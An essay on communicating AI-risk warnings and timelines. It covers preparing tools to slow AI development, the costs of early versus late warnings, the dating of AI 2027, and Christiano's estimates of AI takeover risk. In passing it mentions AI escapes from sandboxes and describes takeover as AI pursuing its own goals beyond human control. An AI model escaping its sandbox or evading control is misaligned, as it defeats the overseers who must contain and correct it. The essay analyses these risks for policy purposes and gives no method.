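A government that can't tell whether powerful AI will come early or late could prepare to slow its development without slowing it yet. Employees of leading AI companies asked for this in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement they published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives.

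In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Companies and countries are under strong pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request and stressed that it was not a call to change the pace of development now.

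Such tools might include ways for one country to check how much computing power another is using to train models, without learning its secrets. In the table above, that kind of information would let two wary governments slow down. It would also be useful if powerful AI came late, for example to check that companies were following ordinary safety rules.

Preparing the option to slow down early is valuable because the tools take time to build. Suppose they cost 1 unit, and there is a 30 percent chance that the world will urgently need to slow down. If the tools are ready, slowing down prevents a loss of 20. If governments start building them only when the need is obvious, they act too late and prevent a loss of only 5. Preparing early therefore prevents an additional expected loss of 0.3 × (20 − 5) = 4.5, well above its cost. It would be worthwhile even if the chance of needing the tools were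 7 percent.

This assumes that governments would use the tools. If there is only a one in five chance that they would, the expected benefit falls to 0.9 and the tools are no longer worth building. RAND observes that no single milestone has changed policy much, which suggests that this is a serious risk. Governments could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance who can call for a slowdown, what evidence is needed and how the slowdown would end, and by rehearsing the decision.

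Governments could also misuse a system for stopping dangerous training, either to stop a competitor's harmless training or to keep advanced AI for themselves. The lawmakers who wrote in September wanted companies to begin pacing immediately, while the July signers wanted only the means to do it. Someone who expects transformative AI next year may reasonably think the July request comes too late to help, but someone who expects it in the 2030s would still see time to build the tools and limit who can use them.

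## Is it safer to warn too early or too late?

Governments will prepare to slow AI development only if somebody persuades them that they might need to. If that person warns of a danger that doesn't arrive, people may ignore her next warning, but if she waits until she is sure, governments lose time they needed to prepare.

How much credibility a scientist should risk by warning early depends on how likely the disaster is to happen soon. Suppose she sees a 20 percent chance that it will happen soon and an 80 percent chance that it will happen later, when the evidence will be clearer. Officials listen to a first warning half the time, but only 40 percent of the time after a false alarm. If she warns now and, if nothing happens, again later, the chance that they listen to the warning just before the disaster is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 40, or 42 percent. If she waits, the chance is 0.8 × 50, or 40 percent,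 so warning now is slightly better.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the danger comes soon and *d* the share of her audience that she would lose through a false alarm. She should warn now if

*d* < *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

If the danger has a 20 percent chance of being real, she should warn as long as a false alarm would lose her no more than a quarter of her audience. At 10 percent, the limit is a ninth. Above 50 percent, she should warn even if nobody would listen to her again after a false alarm. Frequent warnings about unlikely dangers are harder to justify. If each false alarm loses a fifth of the remaining audience, only about a third is left after five, which gives some support to Clark's worry about desensitising people.

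The formula leaves out the harm that unnecessary precautions do, and nobody has measured *d* for warnings about AI. The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather warnings.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, though the share varies across the country. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, those in areas with more false alarms killed and injured more people. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher.

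This doesn't mean forecasters should have warned less often. Simmons and Sutter found that longer notice also saved lives, about as many as fewer false alarms did. They concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes and accepting more false alarms, or by doing the reverse.

Later studies disagree about whether false alarms make people complacent. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 adults in 12 south-eastern states. On average, they thought 39 percent of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the true figure for their counties was about 87 percent. People in counties with more false alarms didn't give higher estimates, and the true figure didn't predict whether people had taken shelter or collected supplies after a warning.

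People who thought false tornado alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Each extra percentage point in their estimate was associated with about 0.8 percent higher odds of acting, so someone who guessed 60 percent had odds about 27 percent higher than someone who guessed 30. False alarms probably don't make people more careful. More likely, people who worry about tornadoes pay more attention to warnings and so remember more of the false ones. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, though 38 percent said they would second-guess them. Respondents also reported feeling relieved and grateful when no tornado came.

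These answers are weaker evidence than deaths. People may misremember what they did or describe themselves as more sensible than they are, and a survey leaves out anyone who ignored a warning and died. The actual false-alarm ratios were also high almost everywhere, so it is hard to tell what a low ratio would do. About 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. Lim and colleagues discuss an earlier survey of 804 people by Trainor and colleagues, which also found that people don't know their county's ratio, but that they were less likely to act where it was higher. So false alarms probably do some harm, though much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

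Failing to warn can also damage trust. Lim and colleagues cite work by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the weather service. A scientist who keeps quiet to protect her credibility will lose some of it if the disaster comes.

Weather warnings are only partly comparable to warnings about transformative AI. The average respondent's county had about 12.6 tornado warnings in five years, and a tornado followed one or two of them, so people got regular reminders that the danger was real. They also learned within the hour whether a warning was false, and heeding it usually meant only a short time in a safe room. A warning about an AI takeover might take years to prove false, and heeding it could mean stopping a large industry. If it proved true, there might be no later warnings to heed. For AI, the closest equivalent to those reminders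 is a smaller incident, such as the escapes from OpenAI's sandboxes this year.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

The American swine flu campaign is a closer comparison, because officials were warning about a single possible catastrophe. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of influenza, and tests suggested around 200 others had caught it. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

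Vaccination began in October, although the strain had not spread beyond Fort Dix. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when the government suspended the campaign because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all. The pandemic never came, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. People often blame the episode for later distrust of vaccines, though a single example can't show how much it contributed.

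The warning was defensible. If there was a 2 percent chance of a pandemic that would kill a million Americans, the expected loss was 20,000 lives, far more than the vaccine was likely to harm. The mistake was to decide too much at once. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a government-commissioned review, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for committing to mass vaccination when they only had to decide whether to make the vaccine. They could have stored it and begun injections if the flu appeared somewhere else. Storing it carried some risk, because some people would have caught the flu before the vaccine reached them. But a public plan to do so would have let officials give a strong warning in March and stand down in October without looking foolish.

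### When scientists say too little

Scientists who fear a false alarm may understate a danger without meaning to. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama". They found that climate scientists had underpredicted at least some of the main effects of greenhouse gases, particularly in the assessments of physical science by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Overpredictions were less common, although sceptics had spent two decades accusing climate scientists of alarmism.

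They suggest that the cause is partly scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. A scientist who predicts something dramatic feels she needs better evidence than one who predicts something dull. One of their cases is the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but this range left out any future acceleration in ice flow, which scientists couldn't yet estimate. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but a planner who used only the range would have treated the effect as zero.

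Such cases can't prove that scientific culture was to blame, because scientists also underpredict when they don't understand the physics. Still, they suggest that modest estimates aren't necessarily accurate. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, describe a dispute between people who want climate scientists to speak out and people who fear losing credibility if they raise false alarms. They argue that both sides overlook that reticence affects more than style. If it changes the estimate as well as the tone, the public can't correct for it, because they haven't been told the original figure.

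Samuel Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, made a similar complaint about his own field in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He thought researchers tired of hype had begun to play down what language models could do, for example by citing an old system's failure as if current ones shared it. He warned that this would damage their credibility when they spoke about harms AI was already causing, and leave people less prepared for larger advances.

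Capabilities then grew faster than most researchers expected. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by the following September.

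Most forecasters were cautious about AI's economic effects, and correctly expected little change in total employment and economic output by now. Someone who responded to Bowman by raising all their own forecasts would have improved those about model capabilities but worsened those about the economy.

### AI 2027

Anyone who publishes a vivid warning has to choose a date. In *AI 2027*, the best-known recent example, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put the date in the title and described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman. They wrote two endings, one in which the companies race and one in which they slow down. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything.

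Yet 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year for powerful AI to arrive, and they thought it would probably arrive later. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

The mode can come well before the median because delays add up. Suppose that five problems could each independently delay a project, each with a 15 percent chance. The most likely single outcome is that none of them happens, with a probability of 0.85⁵, or 44 percent. The probability of one particular delay and no others is only about 8 percent. But the project still has a 56 percent chance of being late. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team tried to describe what was most likely on the most important points, then filled in details that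 were each unlikely.

The choice of year was also partly an accident. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing. By the time he changed his mind, the draft was nearly finished and they didn't want to rewrite it. A co-author later said that the others had found 2027 plausible enough, and that he may also have given some weight to telling people how soon things could happen.

Kokotajlo and Lifland kept changing their median forecasts. The table shows the dates by which they thought there was an even chance that AI would match top experts at almost every mental task.

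| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The largest change came before *AI 2027*, when Lifland's median forecast moved 29 years earlier over a four-year period. He says that in 2021 he was allowing for a bias towards short timelines among people interested in AI safety. That was a reasonable precaution against alarmism, but it seems to have made his forecast much worse.

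Newspapers reported the smaller changes in the other direction. In January 2026 the Guardian published a story saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner carried it under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

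The AI Futures Project replied that such stories had compared the old mode with a new median, and that some had presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's own. Kokotajlo's median had moved two to three years, but a reader comparing the 2027 in the title with 2034 would have thought it had moved seven. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. It had added a note about them to *AI 2027* in November 2025, seven months after publication.

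Events then moved back towards the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace they had described. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 percent, and in November they estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as they had imagined it would five months later. If their latest forecasts are right, the January headlines described a retreat from a date that was roughly correct.

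*AI 2027* doesn't seem to have lost its audience so far by naming an early date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it, and gave advance coverage to a later proposal from the same group to delay superintelligence until 2040. But Ord predicted that if 2027 ends uneventfully, some people will dismiss the authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, because so many heard the year as a firm prediction. He observed that the public treats a named year as the point when it can start complaining that nothing has happened.

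Readers of Ord's *Broad Timelines* argued about whether *AI 2027* should have used a later year. One thought that a date between 2028 and 2030 would have stayed relevant for longer, and that leaders in the field might be prudent to show "a bit of timeline conservatism". Another replied that you could just as easily call it prudent to warn people about a serious risk that might arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50 percent.

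The reader who wanted a later date was asking for a conservative prediction, which would protect the authors' reputation. The reader who defended the early date wanted people to prepare in time, and for that purpose it is conservative to assume that powerful AI arrives early. But a later title would have protected the authors less than it seems, because Lifland's median of 2031 implies that powerful AI would probably still not have arrived by the end of 2030. Any single year was likely to be wrong, so the authors' larger mistake was using a title to express a probability distribution.

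### Warnings that survive being wrong

A warning can be useful even if the danger doesn't appear when predicted, as long as people can tell what the warner claimed. The invented examples below show four ways to express the same belief.

| Form | Example | What people learn if 2027 is quiet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single year | Powerful AI will arrive in 2027 | The forecast was wrong | It hides the uncertainty |
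| Range | There is a 25 percent chance by the end of 2027 and a 75 percent chance by 2035 | Very little | Few people remember it |
| Conditional claim | If nobody slows development, powerful AI will probably arrive in 2027 | The forecast was probably wrong, but only if nobody slowed down | Headlines drop the condition |
| Stated trigger | If AI can run a research project alone by June, companies should pause | Whether AI passed the test in June | People may argue about the test |

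Ranges are the most honest way to express uncertainty about a date, but they are hard to use in conversation. One of Ord's readers said that when he told friends transformative AI might arrive between 2030 and 2040, they found this vague and unhelpful. Another proposed giving three numbers, as American universities do when they publish admitted students' test scores. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is short enough to repeat, and it wouldn't look false if 2027 passed without transformative AI.

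A range can also be so wide that no outcome could prove it wrong. Ord may be right to use one that spans almost a century, but no government will change its budget because of it. A government needs to know the probability that powerful AI will arrive before slow preparations are finished, such as a one-in-five chance within five years.

Conditional claims address a different problem, which is that a successful warning can look like a false alarm. If people slow AI development because of a forecast and nothing bad happens, critics will say the forecaster was wrong. In August, Lifland and colleagues decided that all their forecasts would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. If governments intervene, nobody can fairly hold the resulting delay against them. But their November update is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and the condition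 appears only in the text, which repeats part of the mistake they made with *AI 2027*.

Triggers are useful because people can check them before the disaster. A forecaster who thinks that AI will take over research in 2027 should be able to say what it will be doing by the spring. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but puts the chance of it coming true at around 6 percent. It also says the prediction would have been better if it had been more precise and included intermediate predictions. Readers could then have gained or lost confidence gradually, without waiting for the deadline.

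The swine flu campaign shows why an action should be tied to a trigger. If officials had announced that injections would begin once the flu appeared outside Fort Dix, a summer without such cases would have been a reason to wait. Without that rule, they would have had to admit a mistake to stop.

### Christiano's three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto. He had helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he called his most important sentence. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

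His warning was more careful than that sentence. He said that the chance of a takeover in those three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even if they did. A few days later he told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed (transcript in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

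The headlines kept some of this. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, wrote of a "three-year alarm bell" and quoted the opening sentence without the coin flip or its condition. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, included the number but also the board member's position, although the board member had stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. The subtitle of Wells's article has a top researcher saying that "AI will probably kill most of us".

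That subtitle overstates the quotations beneath it. Christiano said it was reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 50 percent and the chance of mass death in a takeover is 60 percent, the chance of both is 30 percent. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, but the most likely cause of death can still be improbable. Cancer is the leading cause in Canada, yet it accounts for only about a quarter of deaths. Christiano may well believe the danger is greater than these figures imply, but a reader who remembers only the subtitle will hold him to a claim he didn't make.

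A year without an AI takeover should hardly affect Christiano's credibility. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the true risk over the next year is 10 percent, as Christiano says, or 1 percent. If no takeover happens, the probability that he was right falls from 50 percent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.99), or about 48 percent. Three years of full-speed AI development without a takeover would be stronger evidence against him. If his estimate for that period is 50 percent and the alternative is 5 percent, the probability that he was right falls from 50 percent to about 34 percent. It should fall by less if governments slow development in the meantime.

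Most listeners won't do this calculation, and many will remember that an expert said three years. Christiano could protect his warning by saying what he expects to see along the way. His estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence helps, because it will be easier to check in a year than the takeover risk. He would help more by naming something that should happen by the summer if he is right, and something that would make him lower his estimate.

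He did recommend an action with his warning, which was that companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the results from theft. He thought that would take at least months and perhaps a year. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently broken into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to steal most of their work on algorithms. The pause would be an expensive mistake if he has overestimated the danger, so the case for it depends partly on his numbers. The case for better security hardly depends on them, because a company that can't keep out amateurs needs to fix that whether the risk of a takeover next year is 10 percent or 1 percent.
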